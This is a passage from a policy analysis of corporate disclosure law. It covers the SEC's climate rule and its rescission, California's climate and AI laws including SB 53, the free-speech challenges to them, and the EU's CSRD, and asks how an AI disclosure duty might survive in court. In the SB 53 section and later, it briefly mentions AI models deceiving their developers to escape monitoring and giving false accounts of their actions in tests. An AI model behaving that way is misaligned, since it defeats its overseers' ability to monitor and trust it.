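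The most direct way for a government to encourage early reporting may be to set a future mandate. New Zealand's early reporters began when the law passed, two years before it applied. Frontier AI developers already face some disclosure laws, so they have a similar reason to prepare, but most other companies lack one. A government could give them a reason by passing a law that takes effect two or three years later, and could use the interval to test the disclosure questions on volunteers. Companies would have to believe that the date would hold, and after the reversals in Brazil and Canada, many would wait to see whether it did.

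## Basing the duty on US securities law

Companies will prepare for a future reporting date only if they believe the regulator has the power to enforce it. In the United States the obvious regulator is the SEC, but it now argues that it had no power to adopt its own climate rule. Most of that argument would also apply to an AI disclosure rule.

### From proposal to rescission

The SEC proposed the rule on 21 March 2022. It would have required companies to report their climate risks, their emissions (including Scope 3 in some cases), any scenario analysis and internal carbon prices, and the effects of climate on their accounts. Supporters said that standard reports would let investors compare companies. Opponents said that voluntary reporting was enough and that the SEC lacked the authority. According to the Nebraska Attorney General (2026), twenty-four states warned that the SEC was moving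 into environmental regulation.

Over the next two years the SEC narrowed the rule. It dropped Scope 3 reporting, exempted smaller companies from reporting emissions, phased in the deadlines and limited most requirements to material information. The commissioners adopted the narrowed rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two.

Republican state attorneys general, companies and industry groups sued, arguing that the SEC had exceeded its powers. Environmental groups also sued, arguing that the narrower rule protected investors too little. Dewey (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, an analysis for Harvard's environmental law programme, counts nine petitions. They all went to one federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, as *Iowa v. SEC*. On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule pending the court's ruling.

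The court never decided the case. After a change of president, the SEC voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rule, but that July it asked the court to rule anyway. A judgment that the SEC lacked authority would have constrained later commissions more than a vote, which they could reverse. On 12 September 2025 the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through a public consultation or defended it again, saying that the rule's fate was the SEC's responsibility.

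The SEC's proposal of 29 May 2026 to rescind the whole rule was still pending in early December. No court has ruled on whether the SEC had the power to make the rule.

A final rescission could start another lawsuit. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates doubt the reversal is legal. Dewey points to weaknesses under two requirements, that an agency changing its policy give a reasoned explanation and that it consider reasonable alternatives. The SEC used a single paragraph of its economic analysis to dismiss the idea of keeping part of the rule, though it referred back to its legal arguments. If a court struck down the rescission, the fight over the 2024 rule would probably resume in the Eighth Circuit.

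### What the rule required

According to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the release that proposes withdrawing the rule, a company would have had to report:

- climate risks that had materially affected it or were reasonably likely to, including their effects on its strategy and finances
- its board's oversight of climate risk, whether or not the risk was material, and management's role in handling material risks
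- how it identified and managed material climate risks, and whether this was part of its overall risk management
- any climate target that materially affected the business, and material spending to meet it
- its use of transition plans, scenario analysis and internal carbon prices, where material
- the cost of storms, floods and other severe weather, in a note to its audited accounts
- its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if it was a larger company and they were material, with an independent check to follow later

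Much of this came from the TCFD's template, but the weather note went further. A company had to report weather losses and expenses once they reached 1 per cent of its pre-tax profit or loss and totalled at least $100,000. A retailer with a pre-tax profit of $50 million would have reported storm costs of $500,000 or more. The SEC now cites this low threshold as evidence that the rule covered more than material information.

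### Whether the SEC can add to Congress's list

The SEC's power over disclosure comes from two laws. The Securities Act of 1933 covers companies that offer securities to the public. Its Schedule A lists 32 items they must disclose, such as the nature of the business, its capital structure and directors' pay. The SEC may also require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers companies whose securities trade on an exchange. It lists 12 categories of required information and lets the SEC require annual and quarterly reports.

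In 2024 the SEC read these powers broadly, but the SEC (2026) now argues that any new item must resemble those on Congress's lists, all of which concern a company's business or finances. It considers an addition "necessary" only if existing rules don't already produce the information, and "appropriate" only if it is comparable to what Congress listed. A rule requiring companies to name the shareholders who plan to sell in an offering passes this test because it is close to items already in Schedule A, which covers large shareholders' holdings and the purpose of the money raised. The SEC considers emissions and internal carbon prices too different from the listed items, partly because many companies do not use them to run the business.

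Dewey replies that "such other information" is an open-ended grant and the SEC has used it that way for decades. The SEC introduced rules on risk factors in the 1960s, environmental risks in the 1970s, managers' discussion of results in the 1980s and executives' stock compensation in the 1990s, none of which has a direct counterpart in Schedule A. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2026) likewise objects that the proposal contradicts decades of case law and practice.

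Each side can find support in the wording of the two laws. The 1934 Act lets the SEC replace an item that does not suit a class of companies, but only with one "of comparable character". Congress did not put that limit on the "other information" in the 1933 Act, which suggests it intended a wider power there. But the SEC points out that the 1934 Act's list has no similar clause for adding items. The legal basis may therefore be weaker for annual reports, which investors use most, than for the documents a company files when it first sells shares.

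The SEC also disputes the history, saying its environmental rules of the 1970s followed an instruction from Congress, in a 1969 law, to take environmental values into account. Even then it required only a few facts, such as the material costs of complying with environmental regulations. In 1975 it concluded that it generally could not require disclosure solely to promote social goals. That conclusion counts against the 2024 rule only if the rule's purpose was social. The commissioners who adopted the rule said its purpose was to inform investors, and limited most of it to material risks.

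The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that supports rescission, proposes a simpler limit, arguing that the 1934 Act's list covers past results and existing contracts, so forecasting should be left to investors. That limit would rule out far more than climate reporting. The SEC's ordinary rules already require companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties, and the SEC cites those rules as a reason investors don't need the climate rule.

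In *Loper Bright* (2024), decided three months after the SEC adopted the rule, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best meaning of a statute themselves rather than defer to an agency's interpretation. The Heritage Foundation says this obliges the SEC to abandon its 2024 interpretation, but courts would not defer to the 2026 interpretation either.

Another objection is that state law governs how companies run themselves. The SEC says that asking a company how its board oversees climate risk will pressure it to set up a process for doing so, which turns a disclosure rule into a rule about management. Dewey answers that companies would otherwise face differing state requirements, when federal securities law is supposed to give investors consistent information. Both points are fair. Asking companies about their governance does change it, as some supporters of these questions want, but SEC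 rules already require companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk in general.

### Whether the information is material

The SEC says materiality is "inherently rooted in financial considerations", because reasonable investors share an interest in returns. Most of the 2024 rule already applied only to material information. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether that limit would have worked.

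The SEC thinks that requiring companies to report only material emissions would not spare them the cost of measuring, because a company has to measure its emissions before it can tell whether they are material. In 2024 the SEC estimated that reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions would cost a company $151,000 in the first year and $67,000 a year after that. A company might spend a large part of this and then find it had nothing to report. Another might publish immaterial figures for fear of a lawsuit if it left them out.

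Pension funds reply that they need the information for financial reasons. The New York City Comptroller's *Comment Letter to the SEC Re* (2026), written on behalf of five retirement systems with about $329 billion, cites 23 US disasters in 2025 that each cost at least $1 billion. Their losses totaled $115 billion, only about half of it insured. One of the funds' managers maps factories' flood risk and the supply of water that power plants need for cooling. Today's data are expensive and inconsistent, and commercial providers' estimates of physical risk differ widely.

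CalPERS (2026), California's roughly $600 billion public employees' fund, also considers climate risk financially material. It says the main problem is inconsistent information, not a lack of it. Carbon Tracker, a climate and finance think tank, adds that the rule would have helped investors check companies' accounts against their climate commitments. For example, a power company might promise to close its coal plants by 2035 but prepare its accounts as if the plants will earn money until 2050.

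The SEC answers that investors with a climate strategy should pay for their own research, not pass the cost to other shareholders. The New York letter gives this some support, since three of the five systems, with about 73 per cent of the assets, have net-zero goals. But a flood that closes a factory costs every shareholder money, including those uninterested in climate policy. The SEC's argument is therefore stronger against requiring emissions figures from a company that faces no carbon price than against requiring a description of flood risk.

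The SEC's definition also describes investors' common interest as the prospect of a return "from the disclosing company", so a pension fund that owns the whole market could not use it to demand information about damage to the other companies it owns. Dewey thinks the SEC's view of materiality is narrower than the courts', because judges have also treated governance, legal violations and reputational risk as material. But these could all affect a company's finances, so the cases do not show that courts would accept harm to outsiders as material in its own right.

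### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Heritage Foundation notes that the Court has since used it against President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's tariffs.

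The SEC argues that the climate rule has every feature the Court has warned about. The country is divided over climate policy, the rule would cost billions of dollars, and the SEC had never required such broad environmental disclosure before. The SEC has no expertise in climate science, the rule would intrude on state law, and Congress has considered climate disclosure bills without passing them.

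Dewey objects that the major questions doctrine is a tool for courts and does not require agencies to predict how they would lose in court. Under the SEC's approach, any disclosure rule about a systemic risk could count as a major question.

The outcome probably depends on how a court would describe the rule. It set no limit on emissions, and a company could have complied by reporting high emissions and no plan to reduce them. A judge might therefore see it as a disclosure rule, which is normal work for the SEC, and find nothing extraordinary in it. But the SEC now says the rule's real effect would have been to change how companies manage climate risk. A judge who accepted that would look for permission from Congress and find only general language about protecting investors.

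### What compliance would have cost

Press reports give different figures for the savings from rescission. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* gives more than $7.9 billion, while Dewey cites $4.9 billion a year. Both figures come from the SEC's economic analysis but measure different things.

| SEC estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $7.9 billion | The one-off cost of setting up the reporting, for all affected companies |
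| $1.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year | Recurring costs from the second year to the tenth, as more companies and requirements are phased in |
| $4.9 billion a year | One-off and recurring costs together, spread evenly over ten years |
| $35.4 billion to $42.3 billion | The same costs as a single sum in today's money, at discount rates of 7 and 3 per cent |

It would be a mistake to add the $7.9 billion to the $4.9 billion a year, because the annual figure already includes it.

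The SEC multiplied an estimated cost per company by the number of companies, 6,766 in 2025. Once every requirement applied, each of the 2,348 largest filers would have spent about $961,000 a year, and each of the 3,877 smaller and newer companies about $733,000. Although the smaller and newer companies were exempt from reporting emissions, together they would have paid just over half of the total recurring cost.

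Also, the weather note and the related entries in the accounts would have cost more than emissions reporting, at about $527,000 per company to set up and $395,000 a year to maintain. The annual cost is more than half of a smaller company's yearly bill. The SEC removed the most controversial requirement when it dropped Scope 3, but it kept these less well-known accounting requirements, which made up much of the remaining cost.

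The estimates assume that no company has spent anything on preparation and that every company in a group would save the same amount. Many large companies already collect some of the data. About 55 per cent of the largest filers published Scope 1 or 2 emissions for 2023, according to the SEC, which acknowledges that their extra costs would have been lower. But the total leaves out indirect costs. NSSGA's *Coalition Letter to SEC on the Rescission of the Climate-Related Disclosure Rule* (2026), from a group of trade associations, says private companies would have faced pressure from customers and lenders that needed information for their own reports.

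The larger omission is the cost to investors. The SEC accepts that some will find it harder to value companies without the rule, but doesn't estimate this in dollars. The $4.9 billion a year is therefore a saving for companies, not a net gain for the economy. CalPERS argues that rescinding the rule would move the cost to investors, who would have to send out their own questionnaires and buy estimates. A New York City pension official told Chemnick that large investors can ask companies for information through their asset managers, but said this is costly and inefficient.

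These research costs alone might not justify the rule. If 300 large investors each spent $1 million a year on climate data, the total would be $300 million, about 6 per cent of what companies would save. The case for the rule depends more on whether better information leads to better investment decisions. If the covered companies were worth $50 trillion in total, an annual benefit of about 0.01 per cent of their value would cover the cost. That seems modest, but the SEC's analysis contains no estimate of whether the rule could achieve it.

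### The backlash against ESG

Opponents of ESG investing say that fund managers and regulators use other people's savings to pursue political goals. The 2026 release similarly describes climate regulation as a divisive social and political issue outside the concerns of securities law.

The comments on rescission show how partisan the subject has become. A coalition of state financial officers welcomed it, and the Nebraska Attorney General argued in a letter that the rule was unlawful from the day the SEC adopted it. The Oregon State Treasury (2026), which manages a $101 billion public pension fund, opposed rescission, as did pension officials in other Democrat-led states and cities. The SEC's *Comments on Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* also lists letters from senior Democrats in Congress, including Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters. Public pension funds in different states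 have the same duty to earn returns, so this division probably reflects politics as well as financial judgement.

The SEC expects investors and companies to fill the gap by negotiating over what to report, but it also proposes to abolish Rule 14a-8, one of the main tools shareholders use in such negotiations. It notes that Congress assigned the collection of emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, which in September 2025 proposed ending most of its reporting programme. Each change may have its own legal justification, but investors could lose three sources of climate information within a few years.

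As further support, the SEC points out that the EU has removed about 80 per cent of companies from the CSRD and that the ISSB has relaxed some of its emissions requirements. Dewey replies that both regimes still go further than the 2024 rule in many respects. The cuts are good evidence that detailed reporting is expensive and that the EU and the ISSB wanted shorter requirements, but they do not show that either body wanted to abolish the requirements altogether.

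### Applying the argument to AI

Dewey warns that if courts accept the SEC's reading, every disclosure requirement without a close link to Congress's lists or to financial information will be at risk. The SEC would then find it hard to respond to any emerging risk with a new rule.

In an AI rule, a requirement to describe the AI systems a company depends on should be less vulnerable to legal challenge than emissions reporting, because a company's products and suppliers are part of its business. A requirement to describe harm to outsiders would be much more vulnerable. In the earlier example of the $1 trillion accident, the SEC's reading would clearly cover only the shareholders' $50 billion.

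The major questions doctrine could threaten an AI disclosure rule as much as a climate disclosure rule. AI affects a large part of the economy, politicians disagree over how to regulate it, and the SEC has no special expertise in testing models. A rule that required companies to set up new AI risk processes would also raise the objection about state law.

The release could influence later disputes even if a future commission rejects it. The SEC has used its own 1975 statement against a rule it adopted in 2024. Opponents of an AI rule could quote the 2026 release in the same way, and the commission defending the rule would have to explain why it had changed its position.

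The first request for an SEC rule on AI has already failed. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on the business. They would do this within the existing reporting items, without a separate AI section like the one the SEC had created for climate. Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the recommendation, arguing that existing rules, which are based on broad principles, already require companies to report the material effects of AI, and that the SEC should not write detailed requirements for each new technology.

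The committee avoided most of the features that made the climate rule vulnerable. It asked for no new measurements and no scenario analysis, and it asked companies to report the effects of AI only if they were material. The exception was its question about board oversight, which resembles the climate item that applied whether or not the risk was material. But Atkins objected to new requirements as such, so a more careful draft would probably not have persuaded him.

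### Three routes to an AI duty

**Guidance under existing items** would be the quickest option, because the SEC can issue it without the long consultation that a rule requires. The SEC could explain how its current rules apply to AI, as it did for climate in 2010. Companies would cover important AI products and suppliers in the description of the business, material lawsuits over AI under legal proceedings, and serious threats under risk factors. Managers would discuss trends, such as rising spending on computing, in their account of the year's results. None of this needs new authority.

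The climate guidance seems to have achieved little on its own. SEC staff searched 87,865 annual reports from 2016 to 2025 for terms such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas". The share of reports containing at least one term rose most noticeably from 2021, more than a decade after the guidance, so other pressures were probably more important. In 2024 and 2025 the share was about 47 per cent, though the search counted any mention, even a single line of boilerplate.

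Guidance on AI would have the same limits. The SEC could use it to remind a bank to report a material dependence on one supplier, but could not use it to make every bank report such a dependence in the same format. The guidance also could not cover a harm that is immaterial to the company. A later commission could easily withdraw it, and the SEC is already asking whether to revise the climate guidance.

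**A new SEC rule** could require companies to give comparable answers. Learning from the climate rule, its drafters could place each question under an existing item, limit it to material matters and ask only for information that a company already needs to run its business. Each requirement should also make sense on its own. The SEC now argues that the parts of the climate rule are too closely connected for any to survive alone. That argument would be harder to make about separate questions on suppliers, lawsuits and incidents.

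Time would be a problem even for a well-drafted rule. The SEC proposed the climate rule 14 months into one presidential term and adopted it 10 months before the next one began. Most companies would not have reported until their 2027 financial year, five years after the proposal. An AI rule on that timetable would cover systems that companies had long since replaced, and it could still lose its defenders before the first reports arrived. The SEC would need to start early in a presidential term, with a short list of questions and a first deadline soon after adoption.

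**A statute from Congress** would do most to settle the question of authority. The SEC says that climate disclosure is a choice for Congress, and the Heritage Foundation accepts that the major questions doctrine is no obstacle if a statute clearly grants the power. But an AI statute would have to name the subjects that companies must report. The 1969 environmental law gave agencies a general instruction, and the SEC responded with a few narrow requirements. If Congress wants companies to report harm to outsiders, the statute should say so expressly, because a phrase like "material AI risks" would bring back the investor test.

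Congress could also cover companies that securities law doesn't, by applying a disclosure duty to every AI developer above a certain size, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. A duty that begins when a company goes public gives a developer a reason to stay private. The SEC warns that the climate rule may lead companies to avoid public markets to escape the cost of disclosure. Companies could still challenge a statute on free-speech grounds, and a later Congress could repeal it. But repeal would need a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, whereas three of the SEC's five commissioners were enough to adopt the climate rule.

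## Basing the duty on state law

A state legislature can require disclosure without relying on securities law, and it can cover private companies as well as listed ones. California imposed such requirements for climate in 2023. A federal appeals court has since found that much of what California required probably violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

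### California's two climate laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 on 7 October 2023. SB 253 applies to US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California. It requires them to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026, and their Scope 3 emissions from 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. The SEC's final rule dropped Scope 3 and covered only public companies.

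The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers both laws, took its definition of "doing business" from the state's tax code, so a company based elsewhere can qualify through its sales in California. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court estimated SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675. Most companies covered by SB 253 are also covered by SB 261. Dewey puts the total at more than 4,000, based on CARB's preliminary list from 2025.

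The first SB 261 reports were due in January 2026, but the court suspended enforcement and CARB made filing voluntary. By April, more than 145 companies had filed, or roughly one in twenty of those the court estimated the law covers. About half of them appeared to be reporting climate risks publicly for the first time, and many of these were private or smaller US businesses. Dewey found that the reports were entirely narrative, put no figure on the possible financial effects, and did not describe any risk as financially material.

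CARB set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first emissions reports, then moved it to 10 November. It also promised leniency in the first year for companies that reported in good faith.

### When a state may make a company speak

Courts first decide what kind of speech a law compels. Commercial speech, which concerns a business transaction, has less protection than political or moral opinion.

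The most lenient test for commercial speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio required such advertisements to add that these clients might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the requirement because the added information was "purely factual and uncontroversial", concerned the service on offer, and was reasonably related to preventing deception.

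A true statement can still fail this test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a California law that required pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject.

Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech that falls outside *Zauderer*. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going much further than necessary. For other speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what a company says, and few laws survive it. The state needs a compelling interest and must show that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

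A company's description of its climate risks is much harder to defend as a plain statement of fact than a figure for its emissions. A bakery chain can calculate the emissions from its ovens using its gas bills, and an owner who opposes climate policy will get the same figure as one who supports it. If the state instead asks how climate change will affect the chain's strategy, the owner has to predict taxes, lawsuits and customer attitudes. Two honest owners could give opposite answers, and one of them may think the question is misguided.

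### How the courts treated each law

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. District judge Otis Wright refused to block either law in August 2025, finding that both regulated commercial speech. The Chamber's *Opening Brief, Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) argued on appeal that courts should apply strict scrutiny to both laws. It also argued that *Zauderer* could not cover SB 253, partly because emissions reports do not concern a product or service the company offers.

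On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended enforcement of SB 261 while it considered the appeal. The order protected only members of the groups that had sued, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*, but CARB stopped requiring anyone to report. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* noted at the time that the judges at the January 2026 hearing seemed interested in separating standardised metrics from narrative reporting. Their ruling of 9 November made almost the same distinction.

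| Requirement | Kind of speech | Test | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | In force |
| Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Blocked, probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk report (SB 261) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Blocked, probably unconstitutional |

The majority compared Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures to product warnings for investors, since high emissions may signal lower returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that no company has to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court found that California had a substantial interest in informing investors and in reducing emissions, and it credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by 7 to 8 per cent.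 It rejected a third justification, preventing misleading speech, for lack of evidence. It did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

The court treated these emissions as facts even though the total depends on the accounting boundary a company chooses. It seems to have been enough for the court that the accounting method is widely used.

Scope 3 emissions come from other companies' conduct, so the court found disclosures about them too remote from the reporting company's own operations to count as commercial speech. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court doubted that either was accurate enough to justify the burden. California had also submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

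The choice of test mattered a great deal. The court said voluntary reporting or estimates by the state would be less burdensome than a Scope 3 mandate. The business groups had also proposed state estimates as an alternative to Scope 1 and 2 reporting, but the court rejected that argument because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive option.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to SB 261 because it required companies to predict uncertain events, such as new laws and damage to their reputation, and to say how climate change should influence their business models. The court suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reports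 that all three judges agreed to block SB 261, and that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked SB 253 as well.

The ruling applies only until trial, so no court has issued a final judgment on either law. Wright must now decide whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements may be blocked too, although companies had to file their first reports the day after the ruling. Either side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, generally by around 23 November, and the Supreme Court could later take the case. Exxon Mobil has brought a separate First Amendment challenge in another California court.

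### What SB 53 requires of AI developers

SB 53, the California law with the 10²⁶-operation threshold, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment.

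Developers give other information to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027.

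Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

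### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a narrower California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. According to Lawfare, the summary covers details such as the data's approximate size and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* reports, it argued that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face but thought the suit worth following for the constitutional arguments it previewed.

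Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in early March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The result is encouraging for AI disclosure, but it depended partly on xAI's weak evidence. A developer that showed exactly which secret it would lose might do better. SB 53 is less open to the trade-secret argument because it allows redactions.

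xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A free-speech organisation, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, took California's side that July. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* says its brief asks courts to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The climate ruling also helps California here, since a developer's training data are facts about its own operations. Later panels of the court must follow that ruling's legal reasoning unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it.

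### Which AI disclosures are safest

The table applies the climate ruling to items that an AI law might require. No court has ruled on most of them.

| AI disclosure | Closest climate requirement | Exposure to a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, or a list of AI systems in use | Scopes 1 and 2 | Low |
| Incidents that fit a precise definition | Scopes 1 and 2 | Low |
| Text of a safety policy the company already has | None | Low |
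| Results of tests the company has run | Scopes 1 and 2 | Low to moderate |
| How a supplier trained its model | Scope 3 | High |
| How the business would fare in future scenarios | SB 261 | High |
| Whether advanced AI threatens humanity | SB 261 | Very high |

Incident reports are safest when the definition of an incident refers to events that an outsider could verify, such as an AI agent sending customer data to an address it had no permission to use. If the definition instead referred to a company losing control of its AI, people could dispute what control means, and a developer could object that the state was making it accept an alarming description of an ordinary software fault.

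An older Ninth Circuit case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), shows the legal difference between publishing a policy and explaining it. A California law made social media companies report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that the reporting requirement probably compelled noncommercial speech, because companies had to take positions on controversial subjects in the state's terms. A separate duty to post their existing terms of service survived. By the same reasoning, California can more safely require a developer to publish its safety policy than to explain how the policy deals with a list of disputed dangers.

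SB 53 lies between these two examples. Each developer chooses its own method and does not have to say that a catastrophe is likely. But a developer without a safety framework has to write one, and the state's definition of catastrophic risk determines what it must discuss. A developer that considers such risks imaginary could argue, as the business groups did about SB 261, that the law imposes a contested way of thinking.

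Keeping developers' summaries confidential would not necessarily protect the requirement to send them to the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. California could answer that those assessments concerned lawful content, while SB 53 concerns physical danger and large financial losses from a developer's own product. That difference is substantial, and a court might well accept the argument.

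The Scope 3 ruling is a problem for any law that makes a hospital or bank report on how its supplier trained a model. A state would be safer requiring the supplier to publish its own test results and the hospital or bank to say which model it uses and for what. Readers could then combine the two reports.

A requirement to do scenario analysis is harder to defend, because companies would have to predict future laws, technology and public attitudes, much as SB 261 required. A securities regulator might have more freedom to impose it, since reports to shareholders are closely tied to the buying and selling of shares. A state could fund incentives for voluntary scenario analysis, as the Ninth Circuit suggested for climate disclosure, but few companies provided it under the TCFD's voluntary framework.

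The risks that companies rarely disclose voluntarily may also be among the hardest to make them disclose by law. Misalignment, which few of the developers studied by Saeri and colleagues acknowledged, is more disputed than discrimination. A state can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts rather than opinions. It could ask whether a developer tested its model for deception, which test it used and what happened, rather than how likely the model is to deceive its users. It would be informative to learn that a developer had run no such test, and other researchers could check a reported result such as "The model gave false accounts of its actions in 12 of 400 trials."

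California would still need evidence that these disclosures achieve something. The climate ruling relied on years of emissions data from other mandates, and AI reporting laws are too new to have a comparable record. The state would also have to connect the reports to a commercial transaction. Emissions figures inform investors, but SB 53 exists mainly to protect the public, so California might have to defend the reports as product warnings for customers.

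Stricter regulation could be easier to defend against a speech challenge than a disclosure requirement. A law that requires a developer to run a safety test regulates conduct, as a limit on emissions does. Disclosure is a lighter burden in practice, but requiring it directly compels speech.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law can override a state disclosure law even if the state law satisfies the First Amendment. Congress can expressly override state rules, and courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal ones. The business groups in the climate case argued that the federal Clean Air Act overrides California's two laws and that the laws unduly burden trade between states, but the November ruling concerned only free speech.

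The pressure on state AI laws has been more direct. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on many of them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

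An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court victory, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation to override one. In its order, the administration asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national standard for AI reporting that would override conflicting state laws. The commission would then have to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers. The SEC now raises the same kind of objection, a lack of authority from Congress, against its own climate rule.

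Congress has clearer power to override state law, but the effect would depend on the statute's wording. If it set only a minimum, California could still require more, whereas a maximum would cancel any additional state requirements. Disclosure would suffer most if Congress overrode state reporting duties without creating a federal one. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

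## Setting the number of companies and the burden on each

Regulators must decide how many companies a disclosure duty covers and how much to ask of each. When the EU passed the CSRD, it chose to cover many companies and ask a lot of each. It has since exempted most of them, usually before they had published a report, and shortened the list of questions for the rest.

### The original design

The CSRD covered every large EU company. Dewey explains that a company counted as large if it met two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets. The law also covered smaller companies listed on EU stock exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that between 30,673 and 76,556 companies were in scope. The range is wide because most subsidiaries do not have to report if their parent reports for the whole group, and nobody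 knew how many would use this exemption. The Commission assumed that 30 per cent of the exempt subsidiaries would report anyway, which gave about 45,000 companies.

Companies were due to start in three waves.

| Wave | Companies | First financial year, original law | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | 2024 | Those below the new thresholds leave in 2027, or earlier if their country allows it |
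| 2 | Other large companies | 2025 | 2027, but only above the new thresholds |
| 3 | Smaller listed companies | 2026, with an optional two-year delay | Exempt |

The ESRS consisted of two general standards and ten on particular topics, from climate to business conduct. Together they had more than 1,000 datapoints, each a single figure or statement. Companies reported only on the topics they found material, so none had to provide every datapoint.

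The double materiality assessment that identifies those topics is a large part of the work. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026), a study of 905 reports for the 2025 financial year, found that companies reported an average of 30 impacts, risks and opportunities, and 44 in Spain. Only 5 per cent of companies worked from the top down, starting with their business model, while 28 per cent started with a long list and narrowed it, and the rest mixed the two methods. In the second year 82 per cent updated their assessment, so the work continues after the first year.

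The CSRD also created work for companies it did not cover. A reporting company had to describe the risks and impacts in its value chain, so it often asked its suppliers for the information. A parts maker with 80 employees that supplied six carmakers could receive six different questionnaires.

### What the first reports showed

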